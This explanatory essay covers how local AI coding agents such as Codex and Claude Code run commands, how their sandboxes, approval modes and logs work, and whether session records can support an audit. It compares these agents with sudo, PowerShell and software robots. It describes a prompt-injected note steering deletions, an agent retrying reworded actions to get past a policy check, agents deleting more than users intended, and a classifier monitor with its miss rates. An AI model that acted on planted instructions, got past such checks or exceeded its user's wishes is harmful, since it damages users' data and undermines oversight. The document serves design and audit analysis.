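# What vendors of locally running AI agents owe their users in design, and whether agent records can prove what happened

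## Local agents, the vendor's three design tasks and what an audit needs

A locally running AI agent, or local agent, is software on a person's own computer that lets a language model run commands, edit files and use stored passwords and keys with that person's permissions. Two well-known examples are the coding tools Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic. The model usually runs on a company's servers, but the agent counts as local because its commands take effect on the user's machine and real files.

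When such an agent does harm, for instance by deleting a folder that nobody meant to lose, two disputes can follow. One is about whether the company that supplied the software should have designed it to prevent the deletion or make it harder. The other is about whether the session records can prove what happened. They may be incomplete, or someone may have altered them. Even a complete, unaltered record may not show whether the deletion came from the user, the agent, a third party's instructions or another program on the machine.

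### From a prompt to a command

The harness is the program between the user and the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages what it sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), follows a user's request, "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", through the Codex harness and shows where each step happens.

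The harness assembles a structured message with general instructions, a list of tools and a series of inputs that ends with the user's sentence. The earlier inputs include a description of the sandbox (a limit the operating system enforces on what a process can read, write or reach), guidance on when to ask the user for permission, and the current folder. One of the tools, `shell`, has parameters that include a command, a working folder and a time limit. The harness posts the message to the model's server, which turns it into a prompt and runs the model.

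In Bolin's example, the reply contains a summary of the model's reasoning and a tool call (one request by the model to act). The call names the `shell` tool, the command `cat README.md` (which displays the file), the user's project folder and an identifier. The tool call is only text, so nothing has happened on the laptop yet. According to OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for programmers who build their own harness, the company's servers only return instructions, and the programmer controls which commands run.

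The harness then starts the command as a process on the laptop and collects the output. It attaches the output to the same identifier, adds both items to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the server. The model may respond with another tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of them. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user, such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

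That closing message is also model output, so it does not prove that any file changed. The tool calls and their results are better evidence, but even a complete record of what passed through the laptop would contain passages that the laptop's owner cannot read. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block. The model's reasoning also reaches the laptop as a readable summary plus an encrypted part that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

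### Whose account runs the command

What a process may do on an operating system depends largely on the account it runs under. The OpenAI engineer Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex by default has the permissions of a real user and can do everything the user can. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Anthropic also notes in its security guide that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Ordinary file permissions therefore protect a user's files from other people, but not from the user's own agent.

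An agent that runs under a developer's account can reach the developer's credentials, because developers commonly keep the keys to servers and cloud services in files in their home folder. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but Anthropic documents that it is off by default, is unavailable on native Windows, and does not cover the agent's built-in file tools. Even a sandboxed command can, by default, read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so the user or an administrator has to name each one. Codex's default mode is stricter, confining writes to the project folder and blocking internet access, but it too lets commands read files almost anywhere. Its sandbox also covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. As Bolin points out, tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a standard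 for connecting outside tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits.

A command that uses a key can affect systems outside the laptop. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but no such snapshot exists for a remote database or a live website. The remote service receives a request with the user's key and has no obvious way of detecting that a model wrote it.

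Codex on Windows is a partial exception. Its harness runs as the user but starts sandboxed commands under one of two dedicated local accounts that Codex creates, which InfoQ (2026) identifies as CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. OpenAI did this to control network access, because Windows Firewall could not single out the agent's commands while they ran under the user's own account. As a side effect, the operating system can now tell those commands from the user's, which helps with attribution.

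### Who controls what

The vendor supplies the harness and chooses its tools, default settings, log format and the text that accompanies each request. The model provider runs the model on its servers. One company often fills both roles, but they can be separate. Codex can send requests to any server with a compatible interface, and Anthropic documents that Claude Code can reach its models through the cloud platforms Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry. The deployer is the person or organisation that installs the agent and decides what it may reach. In a company, this is usually the IT department, which for example can require the sandbox for every developer. The user types the requests and answers the prompts. On a personal laptop, the deployer and the user are the same person.

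The model provider's copy of a session is only a limited independent check on what happened. The provider receives the prompts and tool results but may keep none of them. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation each time partly to support customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store their data. The provider also knows about the laptop only what the harness sends, so if the harness reports a command's result wrongly, any copy the provider keeps will contain the same mistake.

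The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026, attempts to divide the duties among these parties. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and has a companion report on agents. It makes agent developers (the vendors, in the terms used here) responsible for building the logging architecture. The logs should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the model's reasoning. Developers should also build an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should configure the logging for their setting, protect the logs and make them tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect later changes. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the agents' logs coherent.

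This split suits a company with administrators. It works less well on a personal laptop, where the person responsible for protecting the log may be the one whose conduct is in dispute. A deployer can also switch on only the protections that the vendor has built. Bengio and colleagues address the related duty of isolating the agent from the rest of the machine, and they assign enforcement to whoever controls the product, which for a consumer tool means the vendor. The same reasoning seems to apply to making logs tamper-evident, though they do not say so. They also report a recommendation by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, that agents should visibly act on a user's behalf instead of acting as if they were the user. Agents on laptops mostly do the opposite by default. The document describes its findings as exploratory and is not binding, but laws such as the EU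 AI Act separately impose logging duties on some systems.

### The vendor's three design tasks

A vendor cannot foresee every command a model will propose or every request a user will type, but it controls the harness. It therefore has three design tasks: limiting dangerous capabilities, separating interactive runs from unattended ones, and recording what the agent did.

Codex has separate settings for what a command can do and when the user must approve it, and OpenAI documents three options for each. The sandbox can restrict the agent to reading, let it write within the project folder, or impose no restrictions. The approval policy can make the agent ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask. Never asking is reasonable for an agent that can only read, but if the sandbox is unrestricted, neither setting stops the agent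 from changing the user's files.

In an unattended run, unlike an interactive one, nobody is present to answer an approval prompt, so the prompt protects nobody. The harness has to refuse the action, apply a rule fixed in advance or pass the decision to another program. Problems arise when a setting meant for one kind of run carries over to the other, and poor design encourages this. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox. Users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turn on a mode that ran everything without asking. A person tired of approving commands would turn on that mode, leaving the agent effectively unattended.

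The harness does the recording because the model's request, any approval and the command's result all pass through it. Claude Code, for instance, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home folder, which lets the user rewind or resume a session. A file with enough detail for resuming work may still have too little to settle a dispute.

### Five conditions for an audit

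*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from an audit verdict to what a record must contain to make that verdict defensible. It writes the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under examination, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated rule, r is the party or chain of parties responsible, and σ is the protection on the supporting record. The record must meet a separate condition for each element.

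The condition for s is action recoverability, which has two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the log records for those actions. A log that includes every use of the `shell` tool but omits the commands scores 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

Lifecycle coverage, the condition for c, concerns the phases of a run: attempts, refusals, retries, approvals and handovers. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a first email, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second version. Without those phases, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the check. Nian and colleagues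 measure both the share of phases observed and the amount of missing material, since a log with 90 per cent of its phases might lack one step or a thousand. They do not resolve how to tell a phase that never occurred from one that went unrecorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might make this possible.

Policy checkability, the condition for ν, means that someone can determine compliance mechanically from the record. Responsibility attribution, the condition for r, requires the whole chain from the component that carried out the action back to the person or organisation that started it. Logs tend to preserve only the part of the chain closest to the action. In the paper's example, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not who set it in motion.

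Evidence integrity, the condition for σ, underpins the other four, because an auditor cannot rely on details that someone may have rewritten. Nian and colleagues grade it on four levels:

- Level 0, none: anyone who can write to the file can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry carries a digital fingerprint linking it to the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
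- Level 3, signed: digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

A signature protects a record only from the moment of signing. If a log could be edited for a week beforehand, the signature cannot show that nobody changed it during that week. A signed log can also be authentic but lack the detail that matters.

### Why one missing field can make a rule undecidable

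Suppose a company has the rule "deleting a file requires prior approval", and an agent's log for one afternoon looks like this invented example:

| Time | Tool | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | shell | `ls reports` | success |
| 14:02:19 | shell | `rm reports/2024.csv` | success |
| 14:02:24 | shell | `ls reports` | success |

The second line records a deletion, with the exact file and time, but the log has no approval field. The user may have clicked "yes" on a prompt the harness displayed at 14:02:15, which would comply with the rule. Or the agent may have run in a mode that never asks and deleted the file without anyone's approval, which would violate it. Both cases produce the same three lines, so no method that uses only the log can tell them apart.

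Nian and colleagues state the general condition. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule, and let S be the set of steps whose entries could help to decide it, including approval steps. The rule is decidable only if every field in F appears in at least one entry about a step in S. If any field appears in none of those entries, the outcome is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". The approval need not be on the same line as the deletion, since a separate entry for the prompt would do. Recording ten thousand more commands in the format above would not help. They say this is not a deep result, and the proof follows almost directly from the definitions. It still matters considerably in practice, because the vendor chooses the fields long before anyone knows which rule will be in dispute.

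An auditor should therefore not treat the missing field as proof that nobody approved the deletion, and the vendor should not treat it as a sign that the user did. Later analysis cannot restore a field that was never recorded and left no trace elsewhere. The paper's experiments on lost logs mainly recovered which agent produced which text.

A field that reads only "approved: yes" can fail in the same way. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and a rule the user saved earlier can let a command through without a prompt. If the company requires approval by a person, the log also has to show who or what approved the action.

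All of this holds for what Nian and colleagues call structural rules, which a machine can check against recorded fields. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system with all five conditions, and do not say how high each measure should be. Many real disputes also depend on meaning. If a user typed "tidy up the reports folder" and then approved a batch of commands that included the deletion, a log with every field in place would record the request, the approval and the order of events. A person would still have to judge whether "tidy up" covered that file.

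## How sudo, PowerShell and unattended software robots limit and record privileged actions

Administrators used software to perform powerful actions on their behalf long before language models could do it. The makers of privileged automation tools, meaning non-AI software such as sudo, a scheduled script or a software robot, faced the same choices about limits, supervision and records that agent vendors now face. Those choices give a baseline for judging agents. The baseline for recording is fairly low, because most of these tools can keep a detailed record but few do so until an administrator turns that feature on.

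### sudo

On Linux and similar systems, sudo lets an ordinary user run a command as another account, usually root, which can change anything on the machine. The file `/etc/sudoers` sets out who may do this. Its manual page, Miller's *sudoers(5)* (2025), describes each rule as having the form "who where = (as_whom) what". One example is `dgb boulder = (operator) /bin/ls, /bin/kill, /usr/bin/lprm`, which lets the user dgb run three programs on the machine boulder, but only as the account `operator`.

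Sudo automatically refuses a user who has no matching rule, but the administrator has to write the rules. A rule can fix the command's arguments, set a start and end date, stop the command after a time limit, or require the program file to match a stored digital fingerprint. The manual uses the fingerprint for a backup script in a folder that the operators can write to, so that sudo will no longer run the script if anyone edits it.

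A sudo rule is easy to write too loosely. The rule `/bin/cat /var/log/messages*`, meant to let operators read only old system logs, also permits `cat /var/log/messages /etc/shadow`, which displays the file that holds the machine's password hashes. Allowing every command except a few forbidden ones hardly works, because a user can copy a forbidden program and run it under a new name.

A bigger gap is that once sudo has started a program, the program "is free to do whatever it pleases". Many editors and file viewers let the user open a shell, and sudo neither checks nor logs the commands typed there, which run as root. An administrator can make sudo intercept, log or block these commands, but all three settings are off by default. Interception also cannot cover the shell's built-in commands, or stop someone in a shell from reading and writing sensitive files. Similarly, a person who approves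 a script proposed by a local agent also approves whatever the script goes on to start.

By default, sudo asks users for their own password, not root's, and then does not ask again in the same terminal for five minutes. A rule with the tag `NOPASSWD` removes the password requirement. The password is the closest thing sudo has to a check that a person is present, but it is a weak check. During those five minutes, another program in the same terminal session can use sudo without a prompt. The manual page *sudo(8)* also documents options that read the password from a helper program or standard input, so a script can supply it.

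Scripts also answer sudo's ordinary prompt, which is meant for a person. Ubuntu's *System utility replacements* describes the Linux distribution's switch to a rewritten sudo with a differently worded prompt. Scripts built on Expect, a tool that waits for a prompt and types the reply, timed out because they were still waiting for the old wording.

For unattended use, sudo's `-n` option suppresses every prompt. If the command needs a password, sudo displays an error, exits, and logs the reason as "a password is required". An administrator can also set `requiretty`, which confines sudo to login sessions and so blocks scheduled jobs, but this is off by default. Neither setting detects whether a person is present, since `-n` depends on the caller having asked for no prompts and `requiretty` only checks for a terminal.

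By default, sudo logs both accepted and refused attempts. An entry for an accepted command gives the date, the user's login name, the terminal (or "unknown" if there was none), the current folder, the account the command ran as, and the full command with its arguments. It does not record whether the user typed a password, so a command run under a `NOPASSWD` rule looks the same as one run after the user typed a password. The entry also omits the command's exit status unless the administrator asks for it, so it shows that sudo allowed and started a deletion, but not that the file disappeared. If sudo logs to a file and cannot write to it, it runs the command anyway by default.

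Full input and output recording is a separate feature, off by default. When it is on, sudo runs the command inside an artificial terminal and can save keystrokes, screen output and piped data along with their timing. An administrator can then replay the output with `sudoreplay`. Sudo is stricter about failures here and by default terminates the command if it cannot write the recording. The recordings may contain unencrypted passwords, and sudo begins to overwrite old recordings once their number reaches a configured maximum.

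Anyone who becomes root can edit records on the same machine. Since version 1.9, sudo can send records to another host, where the server described in *sudo_logsrvd(8)* can store or relay them. Log entries are then kept in both places, but recordings are kept only on the remote host. By default, when recording is on, sudo refuses to run a command if it cannot reach a server and stops a running command if the connection breaks.

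An upgrade can remove these protections. Ubuntu has used sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo, by default since version 25.10. According to Ubuntu, sudo-rs does not support input and output recording, or the programs that replay recordings and collect them centrally. The original sudo is still available. An investigator who finds no recording should therefore check which version of sudo the machine used at the time before suspecting that someone deleted the recording.

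### PowerShell

PowerShell is Microsoft's command shell and scripting language, which administrators use to manage Windows. Unlike sudo, it grants no extra rights. Its commands run with the permissions of the account that started it, so it resembles an agent's shell tool more closely than sudo does.

PowerShell's main built-in restriction, ConstrainedLanguage mode, takes effect when an administrator sets up App Control, the Windows feature that controls which programs and scripts may run. Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* explains that under an App Control policy, commands typed at the prompt run in constrained mode, while script files the policy approves have nearly the full language. Unapproved scripts either fail or run constrained. The mode blocks ways of running arbitrary code, such as adding new .NET code or calling methods on unapproved types of object. None of the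 restrictions Microsoft lists covers ordinary file deletion.

The mode matters for agents mainly because App Control gives more freedom to code that somebody approved beforehand, whether or not anyone is at the keyboard. An approved script running unattended can therefore do more than an administrator typing commands by hand. A command that a model has just written seems to belong with the administrator's, because no policy has approved its text.

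PowerShell distinguishes interactive from non-interactive use by the form of the input. Microsoft defines interactive mode as taking a user's command-line input, and non-interactive mode as loading modules and running script files without that input. The definition does not include a test of whether a person or another program supplied the input.

PowerShell can keep two kinds of record, and an administrator has to enable both. One is script block logging, which writes the content of every block of code PowerShell processes to the Windows event log, whether the command was typed or automated, according to Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows*. Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* (2015) explains that this works against attackers who disguise their scripts because PowerShell has to turn the disguised code back into plain code before it can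 run, and it logs each block before executing it. This would also help with agents, because if an agent downloads a script and runs it, the harness may record only the command that started it, while the event log would hold the code.

Gaps remain even when logging is on. *Building a Detection Foundation Part 3 PowerShell and Script Logging*, a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec, points out that PowerShell 7 and the older Windows PowerShell 5.1 write to separate logs, so someone who searches only one will miss commands recorded in the other. On Windows, an administrator must also register PowerShell 7 as an event source before it can write events.

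Transcription, the other record, saves commands and their output. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) describes a transcript header with two fields, "Username" and "RunAs User". They normally contain the same name, but they differ when an administrator has set up a restricted remote connection in which a person works through another account. "Username" then shows who connected, and "RunAs User" shows whose rights the session used. Attribution needs this distinction, but both fields would contain the same name for a local agent running under its user's account.

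Tenable's *CIS Microsoft Windows 10 EMS Gateway v2.0.0.audit*, a file for checking Windows settings against a security benchmark, lists PowerShell transcription as disabled by default. Once enabled, it saves transcripts to the user's documents folder, where a user under investigation could presumably edit them. *WN11-CC-000327*, a security rule for Windows 11, requires transcription to be enabled and the transcripts to be sent to a central log server.

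Microsoft also recommends encrypting the event log when script block logging is used for more than diagnostics, because logged scripts can contain credentials. Each machine encrypts its entries with a public key, and the private key that decrypts them is stored somewhere safer. This protects secrets from an intruder, but it does not prevent deletion or authenticate the log, since anyone with the public key can encrypt a false entry.

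### Software robots

Software robots, sold as robotic process automation, operate other programs much as an office worker would. They follow a workflow that a developer built beforehand, such as opening an invoice, copying the total and pasting it into the accounts system. UiPath, a large supplier, licenses attended and unattended robots separately.

An attended robot works on an employee's computer, in the employee's Windows session and with the employee's permissions. The employee usually starts it and can answer questions the workflow displays. A central server, which UiPath calls Orchestrator, sends jobs to an unattended robot on a schedule or when work arrives in a queue. The robot opens its own Windows session, typically on a machine with nobody sitting at it, using an account and password that an administrator has stored in Orchestrator or a connected password vault.

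These robots do not detect a person either; the company decides in advance whether each one is attended or unattended when it assigns the licence, machine and account. This is cruder than a test at the moment of action but harder to change by accident, since an employee cannot make an attended robot unattended by dismissing a prompt. Other records can also separate the robot from employees. If Windows audits access to a file that the robot deletes, it attributes the deletion to the robot's account. An administrator can undo this separation by giving the robot an employee's account.

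Robots send their log entries to the server, so a copy survives if the machine is lost. An entry typically holds the time, severity level, message, workflow name and version, job identifier, and the names of the robot, machine and Windows account. At the usual level of detail, the log records the start and end of the job and any messages the workflow's developer chose to write. It records individual clicks and deletions only if somebody chose to log them. If the company keeps its old workflows, an investigator can use the version number to find the right one and read its steps, which makes up for much of the missing detail.

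### Privileged access management

Users of sudo and PowerShell may still have access to powerful credentials. Privileged access management products, from suppliers such as CyberArk and BeyondTrust, are designed to prevent this. A vault stores the administrator's password. A person who needs to use it logs in to a gateway, usually with a second factor such as a code from a phone, and may have to wait for a colleague to approve the request. The gateway then connects to the target machine and enters the password, so the person never sees it. The product can change the password afterwards.

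The gateway can also record the session as video, keystrokes or a list of commands. The recording is stored outside the target machine, so full control of that machine isn't enough to edit it. The second factor is better evidence than sudo's cached password that a person was present, but only at the moment of login. Programs that need credentials normally get them another way, using their own identity.

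Some products issue a credential for a single task. When a program asks HashiCorp's Vault for access to a database, Vault can create a new database account that expires after a set time. A stolen credential stops working when the account expires, and the account name in the database's log can be traced to one request. Local agents usually send the user's ordinary credential, so a separate one for each session would at least identify the session. It would do little to limit damage during the session, since an account with permission to delete tables can delete them well before it expires.

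None of this works until administrators route connections through the gateway and close the other routes. Otherwise, someone can bypass the gateway by connecting with a key stored in a home folder, and the gateway won't record the session.

### One deletion in three records

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A user, ana, works on a machine named desk7, and the file `/srv/reports/2024.csv` disappears at 14:02:19.

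If ana types `sudo rm /srv/reports/2024.csv`, the log entry looks like this:

`Dec 04 14:02:19 desk7 sudo: ana : TTY=pts/0 ; PWD=/home/ana ; USER=root ; COMMAND=/usr/bin/rm /srv/reports/2024.csv`

In the robot's case, a scheduled job runs version 1.4.2 of a workflow called CleanReports, which deletes every report more than a year old. In the agent's case, ana types "tidy up the reports folder", and the model responds with a tool call containing `rm /srv/reports/2024.csv`. Ana's own account can delete the file, so the agent does not need sudo. The table assumes ordinary settings and an agent session file that holds messages, tool calls and results.

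| Field | sudo | Unattended robot | Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who or what started it | ana | The schedule, in the job history | ana's request, word for word |
| Account that deleted the file | root | The robot's own account | ana's account, often only by inference |
| Exact command | Yes, with arguments | Only if the workflow logs it | Yes, in the tool call |
| Sign of a person's presence | A terminal name | None; the robot type indicates absence | Only if the harness records the mode or the approval |
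| Authorisation | A rule in a separate file | The decision to publish version 1.4.2 | An approval or saved rule, if the harness records it |
| Outcome | Only if exit status is on | Success or failure of the job | The result as the harness reports it |
| Reason | None | The steps of version 1.4.2 | Earlier messages and tool results |
| Where it survives | On desk7, and on a log server if the administrator set one up | On the central server | In ana's home folder |

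The agent's record is in some ways the most informative of the three, because only it includes a person's request, and it has the exact command, which the robot's log may lack. It is also the easiest to alter, because ana can change it in a text editor and any program running under ana's account can change it too.

Checking the earlier example rule, that deleting a file requires prior approval, takes different evidence in each case. For sudo, the approval is the sudo rule that let ana run the command. The log entry does not identify that rule, so an auditor needs a copy of the rules file as it stood that day. For the robot, the auditor needs to know who published version 1.4.2 and whether that person was allowed to. Both approvals came before the deletion and exist outside the log. For the agent, any approval may have been only a click at 14:02:15, and if the harness did not record the click,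 there may be no other record of it.

The sudo log and the agent's session file can also record the same command. If the file had belonged to root and ana's sudo rules had allowed it, the agent could have run `sudo rm` itself. The sudo entry would then show ana's login name, and perhaps the same terminal, as if ana had typed the command. An auditor with both records could match the time and the command, but an auditor with only the sudo log would probably blame ana.

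### Whether the analogy holds

An investigator can explain the robot's deletion because its instructions existed before the run. The log identifies the version that ran. A developer wrote that version's step for deleting old reports, and somebody published the version. No such document exists for the agent. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that this difference is general. They write that operating systems assume programs that request operations explicitly and users whose intentions are stable, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it goes. They call for a record of "decision lineage": what the agent observed, which action it proposed, what the policy decided, which tool ran and what the result was. Their paper is conceptual and proposes an architecture.

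Older logs most clearly lack the first item on their list. Ana's agent may have deleted the file because ana asked for a tidy folder, or because the model read a note there in which somebody else had written "delete all old CSV files" and treated it as an instruction. The command is the same in both cases. Without a record of what the model had read, an investigator could not tell that the note played any part, and even that record would show only that the note came before the command, not that the note caused it.

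Sharma and Shah are less persuasive on permissions. They want each agent to hold narrow grants that specify the tool, the resources, the permitted parameters, the period of validity and whether a person must approve. A rule in sudo's configuration file can already name the program, restrict its arguments, set start and end dates and require a password. But it cannot easily depend on context, for instance by letting an agent delete only the files it created in the same session. The older tools seem better at limiting actions than at explaining them.

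Fixed scripts also resemble agents in that their input can change what they do. A software robot may read the name of the file to delete from a spreadsheet, so an error in one cell can make it delete the wrong file, and a reviewer could not find the cause from the workflow alone. Some scripts execute text as code, which is why PowerShell's constrained mode restricts the command that does so. An agent still differs from a well-built script because a sentence in a file can add a new step to its task, rather than only select among steps somebody wrote in advance.

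A better reply from vendors is that people improvise too. An administrator with unlimited sudo rights can type any command, including one copied from a bad web page, and the log will show the command but not the reason for it. Sudo comes "AS IS" and without any warranty, according to Miller's manual, and nobody holds its developers liable for what users type. If ana installed the agent, gave it access to the folder and accepted its command, it is not obvious why the agent's vendor should be liable when sudo's developers are not.

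This reply is strong for an interactive run in which the harness displays the exact command and ana approves it, because the harness is then doing roughly what sudo does and ana had the chance to refuse. It weakens as ana sees less. With sudo, the developers supply the gate and the user supplies the command, whereas an agent's vendor supplies the gate and also connects it to a model that writes the command, often one the same company trained. In an unattended run, nobody reads the command before it takes effect, and nobody has reviewed a workflow beforehand as the robot's owner could. The product worked out the commands from a goal that ana supplied. This doesn't decide who is legally liable, but it means the vendor cannot simply claim the same position as sudo's developers.

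The same difference affects how much a vendor should record. sudo leaves full recording off by default, which is tolerable partly because an investigator can ask ana why she typed the command. She may lie or forget, but she was there and can be cross-examined. A model questioned a week later produces new text from whatever transcript remains, so its answer cannot replace the parts the harness failed to keep.

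## Approval prompts, automatic checks and unattended runs in coding agents

The comparison with sudo helps an agent's vendor most when a person reads each command before approving it. Claude Code relied on this kind of approval by default until August 2026, when a second model began reviewing the agent's commands in most new sessions. Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people had largely stopped reading what they approved.

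### Six permission modes

A permission mode decides which tool calls need approval, and from whom or what. Anthropic documents six for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder, and read-only commands | The user gets a prompt |
| acceptEdits | Also file edits and common file commands, including `rm`, inside the project folder | The user gets a prompt |
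| plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that pass an automatic check | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| auto | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever the classifier lets through | The classifier blocks it and the model gets a reason |
| dontAsk | What Manual allows, plus anything a saved rule allows | The harness refuses it |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | A few actions still need a prompt, such as deleting the home folder |

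Users and administrators can add rules that allow, deny or require a prompt for particular commands, and deny rules apply in every mode. The sandbox, not the mode, limits what a command can reach once it is running.

In the earlier example, ana asked an agent to tidy a folder and it deleted a report. In Manual mode, ana would have seen the `rm` command before it ran. In acceptEdits mode, the agent would have deleted the report without a prompt if the folder was part of the project, although the mode's name suggests it covers only edits.

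A settings file inside a project cannot switch on auto or bypassPermissions, so a project downloaded from a stranger cannot use its settings file to turn off the user's prompts. The file can still start a session in acceptEdits. Users can make bypassPermissions their own default. In their first interactive session in that mode, they see a warning and are asked to accept responsibility for what happens. Later sessions skip the warning.

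### How the classifier reviews a tool call

Suppose ana is in auto mode, has typed "tidy up the reports folder", and the model proposes `rm reports/2024.csv`. The harness first checks the saved rules. A narrow rule could allow the command, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for every command that begins with `python`. The harness next lets read-only actions and edits made with the file tools inside the project folder go ahead without review. Since `rm` is a shell command, it goes to the classifier, a separate model that must return a verdict before the command can run.

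According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If that answer is to block, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier's input consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent's arguments cannot sway the decision. It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive in files and web pages. A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like an attempt to take it over. With this material removed, the classifier often cannot identify where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user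 never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

By default, the classifier should block an agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and "tidy up" is too vague to count as permission. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server.

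In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, which Anthropic counts as false alarms. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the real cases but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent to it, a mistake it could also make with Ana's request.

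### What auto mode refuses, and who decides next

Claude Code's default block list includes deploying to a live service, mass deletion in cloud storage, overwriting a project's shared history (a "force push"), and starting another agent with its checks turned off. It also includes writing to Claude Code's own session transcripts, which protects the record from the agent but not from the user, who can still edit the file.

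A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough, but also naming the branch can clear the block, normally for one action only. A user can add restrictions too. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction. The classifier rereads that instruction from the conversation each time because the harness does not store it as a rule, so the instruction can be lost when the harness shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

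The classifier cannot approve some actions. Anthropic designed it never to allow data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own prohibitions of this kind. The harness also has a separate check for attempts to delete the whole disk, the home folder or the working folder. In a terminal, it displays a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such commands immediately. This check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands.

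After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. When the user approves the next prompted action, auto mode turns back on. If the review returns no verdict, for example because the server timed out, the harness refuses the action.

Nobody is there to take over an unattended run, which users start with `claude -p` to process a request without an interactive screen. In March, Anthropic wrote that the harness would end such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working, unless the user has connected a program to answer prompts. The change prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job. It also removes what Anthropic had called "the backstop against a compromised or overeager agent", because an agent that can keep proposing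 variations has more chances to get one past an imperfect classifier.

Unattended runs start in a more cautious mode. Since version 2.1.302, they start in Manual unless the user chooses another mode, and the harness refuses any call that needs approval if no rule or program approves it. Earlier versions could start them in auto mode in some cases, such as when the user had turned telemetry off. When a call still needs approval, Manual therefore prompts the user if someone is there and refuses the call if nobody is, which is how attended and unattended runs should differ.

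The harness classifies a session as interactive or not by how it was started, and cannot detect whether anyone is watching. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. If someone does this in an ordinary terminal window, the session counts as interactive all night.

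### How the default changed

When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* described approval prompts for every file write and shell command as "a safe default". But on 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud platforms would keep the old default for the time being. Users who had already chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch.

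By 28 September, version 2.1.283 had extended the new default to every plan and provider (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again starting with Pro, Max and Team.

As of late November, the documentation lists auto as the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the program on 12 November, gives the same default. Sessions still start in Manual if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, an administrator has disabled auto mode, or the model is too old to support it. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

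### The evidence for the change

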